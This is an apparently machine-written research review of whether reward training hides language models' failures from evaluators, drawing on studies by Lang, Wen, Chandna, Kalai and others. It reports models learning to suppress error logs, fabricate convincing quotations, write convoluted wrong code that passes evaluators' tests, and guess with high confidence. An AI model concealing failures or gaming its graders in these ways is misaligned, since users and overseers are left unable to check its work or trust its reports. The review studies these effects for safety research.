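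Even with a perfect checker, detection can also fall if the reward doesn't encourage the model to admit failures. A perfect checker catches every failure and never rejects a right answer, so the approval formula reduces to $A = 1-f$ and making a failure look convincing doesn't raise the reward. But if the checker scores only the answer, like the program that read only the airline's database, an admitted failure gets the same zero as a failure reported as a success.

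Even when training neglects how failures are worded, the wording can still change, because habits the model learns from its successes may carry over. If most rewarded answers end by announcing that the job is done, the model may become more likely to say so after a failure too. Training discourages abstention more directly, because abstaining always scores zero, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average. Experiments are needed to determine how much training on checkable answers affects calibration and failure disclosure.

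Under neglect, the user misses the failure because, like the airline's customer, they don't have the checker's access. Under concealment, the grader misses it first, and users miss it too only if they share the grader's weaknesses. Zhou found such shared weaknesses among AI judges. He showed the trained model's answers to judges from other companies' model families, which had taken no part in the training. A Llama model's detection rate fell from 52% to 43%, and a Gemma model's from 24% to 8%.

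Concealment and neglect also need different remedies. Developers can reduce concealment with a grader that sees more or checks more carefully. That would not fix neglect, because in that case the grader already judges every answer correctly. Developers would instead have to give some reward for an honest admission of failure, while making sure that the model couldn't earn it by giving up on tasks it could do.

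Both processes need only selection among a model's outputs. The model doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone, or even be able to tell that its answer is wrong. Zhou showed this without any training. He had a model write several answers to each programming task or competition maths problem, and kept the one that the judge rated best. Approval again outpaced accuracy. Since the model's weights never changed, it can't have learned a strategy for fooling the judge. Some of its errors happened to be more convincing than others, and the judge picked those.

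Training changes the weights, so a trained model might in principle learn something more deliberate, but a fall in $d$ would not be evidence that it had.

### When the evaluator sees only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal theory of how reward training can teach an AI system to conceal its failures. It analyses what RLHF teaches the system when the human evaluator sees only part of what it does.

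Their simplest example is an AI assistant that has to install CUDA, the software that lets programs use Nvidia's graphics chips for computing. The evaluator sees only a log file. The assistant can skip the installation, attempt it normally, or attempt it with an extra command that discards any error messages but doesn't make the installation more likely to work.

An evaluator who finds nothing about CUDA in the log has to guess whether the assistant never tried to install it or tried, failed and discarded the error. If the evaluator thinks the assistant is unlikely to discard errors, a log with no error looks better than one with an error, so RLHF trains the assistant to discard them. If the evaluator is suspicious enough, discarding errors no longer improves the evaluation. In simulations with artificial evaluators, the assistant switched between showing and discarding errors at exactly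 the level of suspicion that the theory predicted. A move from normal to silent installation is a small example of the strong version of the detectability view, because the installation fails just as often but the evaluator no longer sees the error.

In the general theory, the system's work is a sequence of states $s$, such as the successive states of a computer, with a true value $G(s)$. The evaluator sees only some observations of the sequence, forms a belief about which sequences could have produced them, and judges the work by the average true value under that belief. This average is the sequence's apparent value, $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$.

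Standard RLHF assumes that evaluators see everything. Lang and colleagues prove that, if the state fully determines the observations, RLHF with unlimited data learns the apparent values instead of the true ones, apart from a constant that makes no difference. It then favours the policy (the system's rule for choosing actions) with the highest average apparent value. We write this average as $J_{\text{obs}}$ and the average true value as $J$.

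An evaluator can overestimate a piece of work or underestimate it. The overestimation error is the amount by which the apparent value exceeds the true value, or zero if it doesn't, and the underestimation error is the reverse. Writing $E^+$ and $E^-$ for a policy's average errors of each kind, we get

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-$$

A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to another policy if it has a larger $E^+$ and looks better overall. It shows overjustification if it has a smaller $E^-$ but actually does worse, because it puts too much effort into making its good work visible. For example, an assistant overjustifies if it prints pages of unwanted detail to prove that an installation worked.

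The main theorem compares the policy that is truly best with the policy that looks best, in cases where neither is best by both standards. The policy that looks best must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the equation. The policy that looks best has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best one, so its left-hand side is larger. Its right-hand side must therefore be larger too, which requires a higher $E^+$ or a lower $E^-$.

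The approval formula is a special case. Suppose every right output has a value of 1, every wrong output has a value of 0, and the evaluator is always sure of its verdict. The average apparent value is then the approval rate $A$, and the average true value is $1-f$. The overestimation error is $f(1-d)$, the share of all outputs that are wrong but approved, and the underestimation error is $(1-f)a$. Substituting these into the equation gives a rearranged version of the approval formula. A falling detection rate is therefore the simplest form of deceptive inflation, unless failures become so much rarer that fewer are approved in total.

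Lang and colleagues use "deceptive" in a sense taken from earlier work, which defines deception as the systematic creation of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. The word doesn't imply that the system intends anything. In an example in their appendix, a policy even hides bad luck, meaning poor results that it had no control over.

The theorem supports the detectability view less than the CUDA example does. It compares two ideal end points, not a model before and after an ordinary amount of training. It also doesn't imply that $f$ stays the same, because the policy that looks best may do worse work than the one that is best. Finally, it assumes a single evaluator who weighs probabilities and averages over them, which Lang and colleagues call unrealistic for people.

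The theory also assumes that the evaluator doesn't know how the system tends to behave. Lang and colleagues show that if the evaluator reasoned perfectly and knew the system's policy exactly, the average apparent value would equal the average true value. For example, an evaluator who knew that this assistant always throws away its errors would not be reassured by a log that shows none. Evaluators can therefore make up for some of what they can't see by learning how a model tends to behave.

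### The objection that training makes models more accurate

The main objection is that reward training plainly makes models more accurate, even when the grader makes mistakes. Rad and colleagues provide the strongest theoretical argument for this. In their analysis, the failure rate on a task changes during training according to

$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{d-a}{\sigma}\,f^2(1-f)^2$$

Here $df/dt$ is the speed at which the failure rate changes, $\eta$ sets the size of the training steps, and $\sigma$ measures how much the rewards vary. The quantity $d-a$, which statisticians call Youden's index, also sets the reward for being right in the approval formula. Everything else on the right-hand side is positive as long as the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. So if the grader is even slightly better than chance ($d > a$), the failure rate keeps falling towards zero, though more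 slowly when the grader is poor. If this equation fully described training, the strong version would be false for every task that the model sometimes gets right.

Experiments with random grading errors support the theory. Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python programs and deliberately corrupted its rewards. Accuracy rose when $d-a$ was positive and fell when it was negative. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varied the rates at which a grader passed wrong programs and failed right ones. The model's best test score was 0.892 with both rates at 5%, 0.869 with both at 30%, and 0.781 with both at 50%, where a pass carries no information. Nearly all of these figures come from single training runs, so small differences between them mean little.

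But if a grader passes wrong answers at random, no type of wrong answer is more likely to pass than another, so the model has nothing to exploit. A person or an AI judge errs more systematically and will repeatedly pass a well-presented mistake. The equation describes the direction of training at a given moment, and Rad and colleagues note that $d$ and $a$ may drift during training. If the model moves from obvious errors to convincing ones, $d$ falls towards $a$ and the pressure towards right answers weakens.

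Training still favors right answers, though, as long as they score slightly higher than the most convincing errors. The strong version therefore also has to assume that either the grader passes some errors as readily as right answers, the model never finds the right answer, or developers stop training before the small advantage has had much effect. All of these assumptions are plausible at the boundary, but the moderate version doesn't need them.

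Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested what happens when a grader passes the same errors every time. He trained small coding models on 250 short Python tasks from a public collection, using a reward based on the roughly three tests that come with each task. Some wrong programs pass these tests. For comparison, he repeated the training with a reward based on roughly a hundred additional tests per task. He registered the main comparisons in advance.

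In Zhang's first model, the weak tests inflated the reward by about 8 points. But on new tasks, the model trained on the weak tests scored only 0.2 points below the one trained on the stronger tests, and both were more accurate than before training. Wrong programs that earned a reward were about as common in the first training steps as at the end, and the untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. Zhang cautiously concludes that training selected among existing errors and didn't teach the models to exploit the tests.

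This counts against the detectability view as well as against learned performativity. The grader had a persistent blind spot, but the models' failures didn't increasingly fall into it over 400 training steps. Zhang limits the finding to models of this size (1 to 1.5 billion weights) and to short training. A difference between his grader and Zhou's might also explain their opposite results. A test runs the program, so a confident comment or a tidy layout can't help a wrong program pass, whereas an AI judge reads the answer and can be swayed by such things. If this explains the results, concealment depends on graders that respond to presentation, and an incomplete set of tests may not be enough to produce it.

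### A boundary that moves

Defenders of the view can accept that training makes models more accurate and reply that people then give the models harder work. Tasks that were at the limit of a model's ability become routine, and it fails less often on them, but it may fail on the new tasks about as often as it used to fail on the old ones. The claim is then about tasks at a fixed distance from the limit of a model's ability, even as that limit moves. Greenblatt similarly thinks that tests on a fixed set of tasks can't show whether the problem is going away, because the tasks at the limit change as models improve.

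This reply risks making the view impossible to refute. Suppose we define the boundary as the tasks on which a model fails 60% of the time. Then the failure rate at the boundary is 60% both before and after training, whatever training does. The strong version's claim about $f$ would be true by definition and would provide no information about AI models.

One solution is to drop the claim about $f$ and rely on the claim about $d$. We choose one set of tasks that the model fails 60% of the time before training and another that it fails 60% of the time after training, and ask the same evaluators to judge the results. The view predicts that they will catch fewer of the trained model's failures, and it would be wrong if they caught as many or more.

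Another option is to measure difficulty without using the model under test, either by the average success rate of a varied group of models, as Zhou and colleagues do, or by the time a skilled person needs. Suppose a model can reliably do ten-minute tasks before training and thirty-minute tasks afterwards. We could compare its failure rate on twenty-minute tasks before training with its failure rate on one-hour tasks afterwards, since both are twice its reliable limit at the time. The definition doesn't require these rates to be equal, and if the model failed 60% of the time before and 35% afterwards, the strong version would be false. Researchers would have to choose the measure of distance in advance, because "twice as long" and "ten minutes longer" select different tasks and could give different answers.

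A claim about relative difficulty can certainly turn out to be wrong, as Greenblatt's forecast for April 2027 still might.

Matching the tasks also guards against misleading support for the moderate version. Suppose a model gets 60 out of 100 tasks wrong, with 30 obvious errors and 30 subtle ones. An evaluator who catches all the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones has a detection rate of 50%. If training then removes 20 of the obvious errors and changes nothing else, the failure rate falls by 20 points, to 40%. The evaluator now catches only 10 of the 40 remaining errors, so the detection rate falls by 25 points, to 25%. The detection rate has changed more than the failure rate, even though no error has become more convincing and users are better off.

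Something like this probably happens in practice, since Zhou and colleagues found that the errors of more capable models were harder to catch. Wen and colleagues guarded against it by comparing detection only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. This makes a fall in $d$ much better evidence that the errors themselves have changed.

Concealment and neglect also need separate tests, because someone who chose between them after seeing the results could explain a fall in $d$ under almost any kind of grader. Concealment predicts that $d$ will fall when the grader responds to presentation, and that it will fall less when a program checks the answers. Neglect predicts a fall even when the program checks perfectly, unless the reward also covers admissions of failure. In Zhou's comparison, the gap by which the judge's approval exceeded accuracy widened only when the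 judge supplied the reward, which favours concealment. The comparison is a weak test of neglect, because the models gave short answers in a fixed format and had little opportunity to admit failure.

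## What happened when models were trained on human approval

The detectability view makes one claim about how often models fail and another about how often those failures are detected, so a test has to measure both on the same tasks, before and after reward training. In 2024, Wen and colleagues ran the first direct test of this kind with human judges. People approved the models' work more often after training, although it was hardly more accurate. A later re-examination of their code raised doubts about how far this result applies to ordinary RLHF.

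In most earlier experiments on misleading models, researchers caused the behaviour deliberately. They told a model to deceive people, trained it on malicious examples or gave it a reward with an intentional loophole. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether a model would become misleading when nobody intended it to, and they described their procedure as standard RLHF. Much of the later dispute is about whether that description was accurate.

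### Two tasks and three imitations of a human grader

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. Three to five people without a time limit had established the right answer to each question. Wen and colleagues cut the four possible answers to two, the right one and the most popular wrong one, so a model that guessed would be right about half the time. The model had to choose an answer and argue for it.

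The programming task came from APPS, a collection of difficult algorithm problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, and each problem had 34 tests on average.

Wen and colleagues started with Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, both with about 7 billion weights. They first trained each model to imitate example answers, and the "before" measurements describe the models after this training. They then applied RLHF with three rewards, each meant to stand in for a human grader.

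The first reward for the reading task came from a task-specific reward model that imitated people's verdicts on arguments about such passages. The second came from a general reward model trained on data from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers and pick the better one. Developers widely use this data, so the second reward is closer to commercial practice.

For programming, Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward was computed automatically, as in RLVR, but it approximated a quick human check. It correlated with the human evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

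People then judged both versions of each model, before and after RLHF, on 250 questions per task. For reading, 35 evaluators recruited through the freelancing site Upwork had three minutes per answer with the passage in front of them, which is enough time to skim 5,000 tokens but not to read them. For programming, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes per program and could write and run tests. Evaluators rated their confidence that the output was right on a five-step scale from 0% to 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. They earned more for correct verdicts, never judged the same question twice, and didn't know which version had produced an output.

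### More approval and less detection

The table gives the results in percentage points and percentages. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted ($1-d$), before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
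| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

On QuALITY, the detection rate $d$ fell from 59% to 35% with the task-specific reward and from 53% to 30% with the general reward. In programming, it fell from 70% to 52%. The widely cited 24.1-point rise in false positives on QuALITY is from the task-specific reward, and the equivalent rise in programming is 18.3 points. After the task-specific training, the evaluators were wrong more often than random guessing would have been.

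Wen and colleagues report that accuracy barely increased, if at all, across the three runs. With the general reward, it fell by 1.8 points.

These figures also show where the extra approval came from. Let $W$ be the share of all outputs that are wrong but approved, $A$ the approval rate and $E$ the evaluators' error rate. Adding $A$ to $E$ counts $W$ twice and every right output once, whether approved or rejected. Subtracting the accuracy, $1-f$, leaves only the wrong outputs, so

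$$W = \frac{A + E - (1-f)}{2}$$

With the general reward, approval ($A$) rose by 9.4 points, the evaluators' error rate ($E$) rose by 7.4 and accuracy fell by 1.8. The share of answers that were wrong but approved ($W$) therefore rose by 9.3 points, which accounts for almost all of the rise in approval. If accuracy stayed level in programming, $W$ rose there by about 14 points, which again accounts for almost all of the rise in approval. If accuracy also stayed level with the task-specific reward, $W$ rose by about 11 points while approval rose by only 6, so the evaluators must have approved fewer right answers.

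Error rates rose for 71% of the evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the result. Evaluators also tried just as hard with the trained models. The reading evaluators used their full three minutes with both the original and trained models, and the programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

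### How the errors changed

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but evaluators found the trained version's inventions more convincing. One question was about open-access journals, which anybody can read for free. The untrained version backed its answer with a vague account of how publishers might end up with more money. The trained version backed the same answer with quotations that named studies and gave large dollar amounts. Wen and colleagues classify these quotations as fabricated. The evaluator agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as a reason.

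Some misleading quotations were real. When asked whether the Belphins in a science-fiction story were robots or an alien race, both versions of the model wrongly answered that they were aliens and quoted lines from the story. An evaluator noticed that the untrained version's quotation didn't rule out robots, but accepted the lines the trained version quoted. The untrained version's arguments also sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which revealed the error. The trained version's arguments were more likely to support the same answer throughout.

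In programming, the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer helper functions, the small named pieces into which programmers usually divide their code. In one pair of wrong programs, the untrained model's program was laid out clearly enough for an evaluator to see that it had missed a condition. The trained model's program was too convoluted to check by reading, so the evaluator wrote three tests, and the program passed them all. But it passed only 32.6% of the official tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58.1%.

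The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Its wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. We would expect this after training on the two easiest tests, because people also tend to write easy tests.

Some of these errors may have been harder to find because the programs were closer to being right. In another pair, the untrained model's program passed none of the official tests and the trained model's passed 26.8%. Both count as failures, so the failure rate doesn't reflect the improvement. The pair with the tangled code shows that this doesn't explain every case, but Wen and colleagues don't separate the two causes.

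No reader or reward model took part in the training in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, so the result is evidence that an incomplete set of tests can sometimes make errors harder to detect on its own. Zhang's later experiment with weak tests suggested the opposite, but he only counted wrong programs that passed the training tests and didn't ask people to look for the errors.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness and had people judge 160 of the questions. Accuracy improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with training on human approval. The reward depended only on the answer, so the reading model's explanations became unconvincing, and its evaluators often marked themselves as unsure. In programming, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated.

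The control supports concealment over neglect, which would predict a clear fall in detection even with a perfect grader.

### What the models and graders could see

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll posted *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* on the forum LessWrong, reporting serious problems with the reading experiment. The critique later appeared in the blog-post track of the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. They had meant to build on the experiment by replacing human feedback with AI feedback, and began by re-running the original code with the general reward.

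At first the result that Wen and colleagues had found held up: reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained models answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The pre-RLHF model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B in 88.5% of cases, which they hadn't known.

Chandna and colleagues traced the habit to the length of the stories. Because of the software's settings, the training code cut each story off after about 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Llama 2 can process 4,096 tokens, so the model's own limit would have required much less cutting. The researchers then gave GPT-4o each full story and its shortened version, and asked whether the shortened version still contained enough to answer the question. GPT-4o rated it insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation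 questions. These figures are an AI model's judgements, but GPT-4o answered more than nine in ten of the questions correctly from the full stories, so it was probably capable of the task.

The reward models had even less information. When scoring an answer during RLHF, they received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story. The task-specific reward model had also learned from examples without the story. It could learn which arguments resembled ones people had accepted, but it couldn't check a quotation against the text.

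The model could therefore seldom work out the right answer, and the grader could seldom recognise it. So the model lost no reward by always choosing the same letter, and writing better arguments was one of the few ways it could still get more.

The programming experiment had milder versions of the same fault. It cut off the ends of roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit may have encouraged dense code, and that the missing text may have led the model to write complicated code to cover cases it couldn't see. But they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the result.

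### Training again with the full story

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the general type of reward, this time giving the full story to both the model and its grader. The longer text would not fit into Llama 2, so they used Llama 3.1, a newer model with 8 billion weights and room for 128,000 tokens. They also changed the prompts to require the model to reason before choosing an answer, instead of choosing first and explaining afterwards. The new prompts described a checker that compares quotations with the story and marks each one as verified or unverified, and included an instruction for the grader not to trust the unverified ones.

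In the corrected version of the experiment, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, so the failure rate $f$ fell by 23 points. Reward rose along with accuracy. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

The training curve in their appendix starts lower, at 36%, and ends at 70%. A model that always gave an answer would score about 50% by guessing, so the low start suggests that some responses didn't include one. Chandna and colleagues report that responses sometimes reached the length limit before giving an answer, and that this happened less often as the model learned the format. Part of the improvement may therefore come from finishing more answers, but that doesn't explain the final 70%, which is far above the score expected from guessing.

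To find out how much the full stories mattered, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and new prompts but restored the original faults by cutting the stories short and hiding them from the grader. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full stories made a large difference to what the model could learn. But accuracy no longer fell as reward rose.

This second result is hard to reconcile with their summary, which attributes the original pattern entirely to the missing information. If that were the whole cause, removing the information again should have brought the pattern back. The newer model or the new prompts must have removed the pattern, but Chandna and colleagues didn't test these separately. Each run took eight specialised processors about three days, and they had a university's computing budget. They argue that either cause would show that the original finding was fragile, since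 it should not depend on one older model or a particular prompt.

The disputed fall in accuracy was also small, at 1.8 points, or about five questions in 250. Wen and colleagues' main claim was that accuracy had not improved. Chandna and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" only for cases where reward rises and accuracy falls. But a model whose accuracy stays near 50% while its arguments earn more reward would fit the strong version of the detectability view just as well.

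### Whether the faults were part of the design

Wen and colleagues replied to the criticism in the version posted on LessWrong. They describe their work as a "model organism", something researchers build to study a problem, and the flawed reward models as an intrinsic part of it. They hadn't prompted the models to deceive, given them deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. In their view, an exploitable reward doesn't make the resulting behaviour intentional, because nearly every practical reward has some weakness. They also stress that fooling a flawed reward model is very different from fooling a person, which the models did without any training on the evaluators' own verdicts.

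The researchers make two points about the realism of their setup. First, several popular training tools cut long texts, and many companies may lack the computing power to train on full ones, even if the largest laboratories have it. Second, they withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document, as earlier research on supervising AI had done.

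Chandna and colleagues answer that the paper never mentioned these choices, and that the judges in the earlier research had other help. Some judges heard two sides debate, and a tool confirmed which quotations were real. Chandna and colleagues consider the missing information a bug that a commercial developer would want to fix.

The reply is more persuasive about the grader than about the model. People do approve long reports without reading the sources, and a reward model that learns from their approval will have a similar blind spot. But a grader's lack of time doesn't justify hiding most of the document from the model that has to answer the question. A commercial assistant that summarises a contract has usually received the whole contract. The original reading experiment therefore resembles a case where a model lacks the information it needs and cannot report this, because the model in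 the experiment had to choose A or B.

The dispute over whether the researchers intended the effect matters less for the detectability view, because errors that become harder to notice cause users the same problem either way. The effect's importance depends on whether the conditions that produced it are common in real training.

### Ability and incentive together

Comparing the two reading experiments suggests an explanation, though neither group puts it this way. In the original, the model couldn't answer most questions because it didn't have the text, and right answers earned little extra reward because the grader couldn't recognize them. With such a grader, Rad and colleagues' equation predicts no change in the failure rate, and accuracy hardly moved. Once the model and the grader both had the story, the model could answer correctly and earned more reward for doing so, and the failure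 rate fell.

This fits the idea that limited ability and training incentives act together. A model that saw the full story might still learn mainly to persuade if its grader hadn't seen it, and a model that saw only part of the story could not learn to be right very often, even with a fully informed grader. Chandna and colleagues didn't re-test either case, because they gave the full story to both the model and the grader or to neither. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model's better information and how much from the grader's.

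Wen and colleagues' control run comes closest to separating them. In that run, the grader always knew the right answer, and accuracy on the reading task rose. But they don't say whether the model saw full or shortened stories. If the stories were shortened, the model must have found another clue to the answers, such as which option sounded more plausible without the text.

In the re-test, $f$ fell by almost half, which counts against the strong version of the detectability view on these questions. Defenders of that view could object that the questions were no longer at the limit of the model's ability once it had the text. That may be true, but most of the original questions weren't at the limit either. They were well beyond it, because they were impossible to answer from what the model saw.

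### Detection after the correction

The re-test measured how often the corrected model failed, but no human judges saw its answers, so the evidence on detection still comes from the original study. People in that study missed more errors after the model was trained. The shortened stories don't change this finding, because the evaluators had the passages themselves. The faults only make it doubtful that ordinary training would produce errors of that kind.

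In the corrected set-up, the model's errors might have become easier or harder to detect. Marking false quotations should have made invented evidence less rewarding, but the new prompt's instructions to keep an assertive tone and focus on clarity and persuasiveness might have made the remaining errors harder to catch.

Users could have been better off after the corrected training even if they had become much worse at detecting wrong answers. Suppose they had approved 46.7% of the wrong answers before that training and 70.2% after it, as people did in the original experiment with the general reward. Because the error rate $f$ fell from 51% to 28%, the share of all answers that were wrong but approved would still have fallen, from about 24% to 20%. In the original experiment, that share rose by 9.3 points because accuracy did not improve enough to offset the loss of detection.

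The programming result is probably the better evidence for the detectability view now. The model saw the whole description of most problems, and the reward depended on what its programs did when they ran. The released model from before RLHF solved about 35% of the problems when Chandna and colleagues tested it, so the tasks were hard but not impossible. Detection still fell by 18 points. But the judgements came from only ten students, and the rise in their error rates was only just statistically significant ($p = 0.049$). The cut descriptions and the limit on program length may also have contributed to the result, and nobody has re-run the experiment without them.

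Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, including Fluri, argue in *Position* (2026) that studies of human-like misbehaviour in AI often report results from a single set-up without checking whether small design choices produced them. In one check, they scored the same model outputs with different AI judges and scoring rules, and the measured rate of misbehaviour ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. The original reading experiment and the re-test are both open to this criticism. The re-test used one reward and one newer model, and it changed several things at once.

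No one appears to have repeated the human part of Wen and colleagues' study, with or without the corrections. The nearest later work is *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which compared a model before and after RLHF on three sets of prompts. After training, more than 80% of its responses received the top satisfaction score, a 48% increase. On a set of prompts called Marketplace, all four kinds of misleading language that the study tracked became more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. Satisfaction and misleading language rose together, but satisfaction scores don't measure how often readers detected the misleading language. A reader may give the top score to a response containing an unverified claim because they missed the claim, because they noticed it and didn't mind, or because it was true.

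## What training on checkable answers does to confidence and admissions of failure

Training can make a model's failures harder to notice even when a program checks every answer correctly, because the reward ignores how sure the model sounds, whether it declines to guess and whether it admits that an attempt failed.

### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam. If the exam gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a student who doesn't know the answer should guess. The researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for one co-author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

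If two models know the same things, but one admits when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the guesser will score higher because some of its guesses will be right. Kalai and colleagues focused mainly on published tests, and these tests influence which models developers build and release. In the simplest form of RLVR, the same scoring rule is the training reward, so the incentive to guess directly affects the model's weights.

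An exam can discourage guessing by taking points off for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points. If the model has a probability $q$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$q-\lambda(1-q)=(1+\lambda)q-\lambda$$

Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when $q$ is greater than $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With no penalty, the model should answer if it has any chance of being right. With $\lambda=1$ it should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with $\lambda=3$ only if it is more than 75% likely. Abstaining always earns 0, so the model should answer wherever the figure in this table is positive.

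| Chance of being right | Average score, $\lambda=0$ | Average score, $\lambda=1$ | Average score, $\lambda=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Guessing instead of abstaining lowers a model's failure rate, but it also makes the remaining failures harder to detect. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and has a one in four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it abstains on those 40, its failure rate $f$ is 40%, because an abstention leaves the task undone, but the user knows about every failure. If it guesses, about 10 of the guesses are right, so $f$ falls to about 30% even though the model has learned nothing new about the questions. The other 30 guesses are wrong answers that look like right ones, so a user who can't check them detects almost none of the failures.

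*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but its accuracy was slightly lower. When the questions came with the scoring rules, GPT-5-mini was more accurate than o4-mini.

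The researchers also stated the scoring rule to four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more when the rule was stricter, but they still answered too often. Under rules equivalent to losing 3 or 9 points per error, all four scored below zero, which is worse than never answering. These models had been through many kinds of training, so the test can't show how much of their overconfidence came from RLVR.

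### Confidence after training on right answers

Pre-training tends to produce calibrated models because, as Kalai and colleagues explain, a model predicts text best when the probabilities it gives to continuations match how often they occur. Rewarding right answers doesn't have this effect.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured what such a reward did to Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. They trained it on maths problems with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm for RLVR. For each problem, GRPO samples a group of answers from the model, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes the tokens of answers with above-average rewards more likely and the tokens of the others less likely.

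To measure calibration, the researchers sorted answers into bins by confidence and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. The positive calibration error (PCE) includes only the overconfident bins:

$$\text{PCE}=\sum_{c_m>p_m}\frac{n_m}{N}\,(c_m-p_m)$$

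Here bin $m$ contains $n_m$ of the $N$ answers. Their average confidence is $c_m$, and a share $p_m$ of them are right.

Across five sets of maths problems, training raised average accuracy from 49.0% to 60.4%. PCE rose from 0.312 to 0.362, but ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248. PCE adds up only some of the gaps that ECE does, so it could not be larger than ECE if $N$ counted all the answers. Ma and colleagues therefore probably averaged over the overconfident bins alone. If so, the trained model was overconfident on a smaller share of its answers, but by a wider average margin on those answers.

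Confidence rises because a model gets the most reward on any one problem by putting all its probability on a single right answer, and nothing in the reward encourages it to leave probability on other answers. Ma and colleagues argue that the model then becomes just as confident when its answer is wrong. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult school competition, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, although the trained model solved only 42.5% of them.

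These figures use the probability that the model gave to its own words, which most users never see. The researchers also had the model state its confidence as a number. This stated confidence became somewhat less inflated, with PCE falling from 0.426 to 0.363. But it also became less useful for finding errors, with AUROC falling from 0.609 to 0.532, where 0.5 is chance. A user who checked only the answers with the lowest stated confidence would have been little better at finding errors than one who checked answers at random.

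This loss of discrimination fits the moderate version of the detectability view, because failures became rarer and harder to tell from successes. But training may have fixed only the mistakes that the model already doubted. Ma and colleagues don't compare the same failed problems before and after training, which Wen and colleagues did with their human judges.

On the 2024 AIME problems, which had been well beyond what the model could reliably solve, the failure rate fell by 15 percentage points after training. This is evidence against the strong claim that reward training hides failures without making them less frequent. The claim might still hold for problems beyond the model's new reliable range, but testing that would require harder problems.

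### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers can ask a model to state its confidence and include that number in the reward. A method called RLCR subtracts the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated confidence $c$ and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A right answer receives $1-(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one receives $-c^2$, so the penalty for a wrong answer rises from almost nothing at low confidence to almost a full point at high confidence.

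In Ma and colleagues' comparison, RLCR reduced the average PCE of stated confidence from 0.363 to 0.128. Its average accuracy was 56.5%, against 57.4% for ordinary GRPO with stated confidence. RLCR did worse on the hardest problems, solving 32.8% of the 2024 AIME set against GRPO's 40.0%, but did slightly better on the three easier sets. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

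Ma and colleagues attribute such losses to a conflict between accuracy and calibration. They prove that when a model is overconfident, and more confident on average when it is right, the change in its weights that raises accuracy works against the change that improves calibration. Their method, DCPO, rewards the reasoning and answer tokens only for correctness, and rewards the tokens that state the confidence for matching a blend of that answer's correctness and the success rate of the whole group. With DCPO, average accuracy was 60.8%, about the same as with ordinary GRPO, and PCE was 0.126. They tested only one model, on maths and programming problems.

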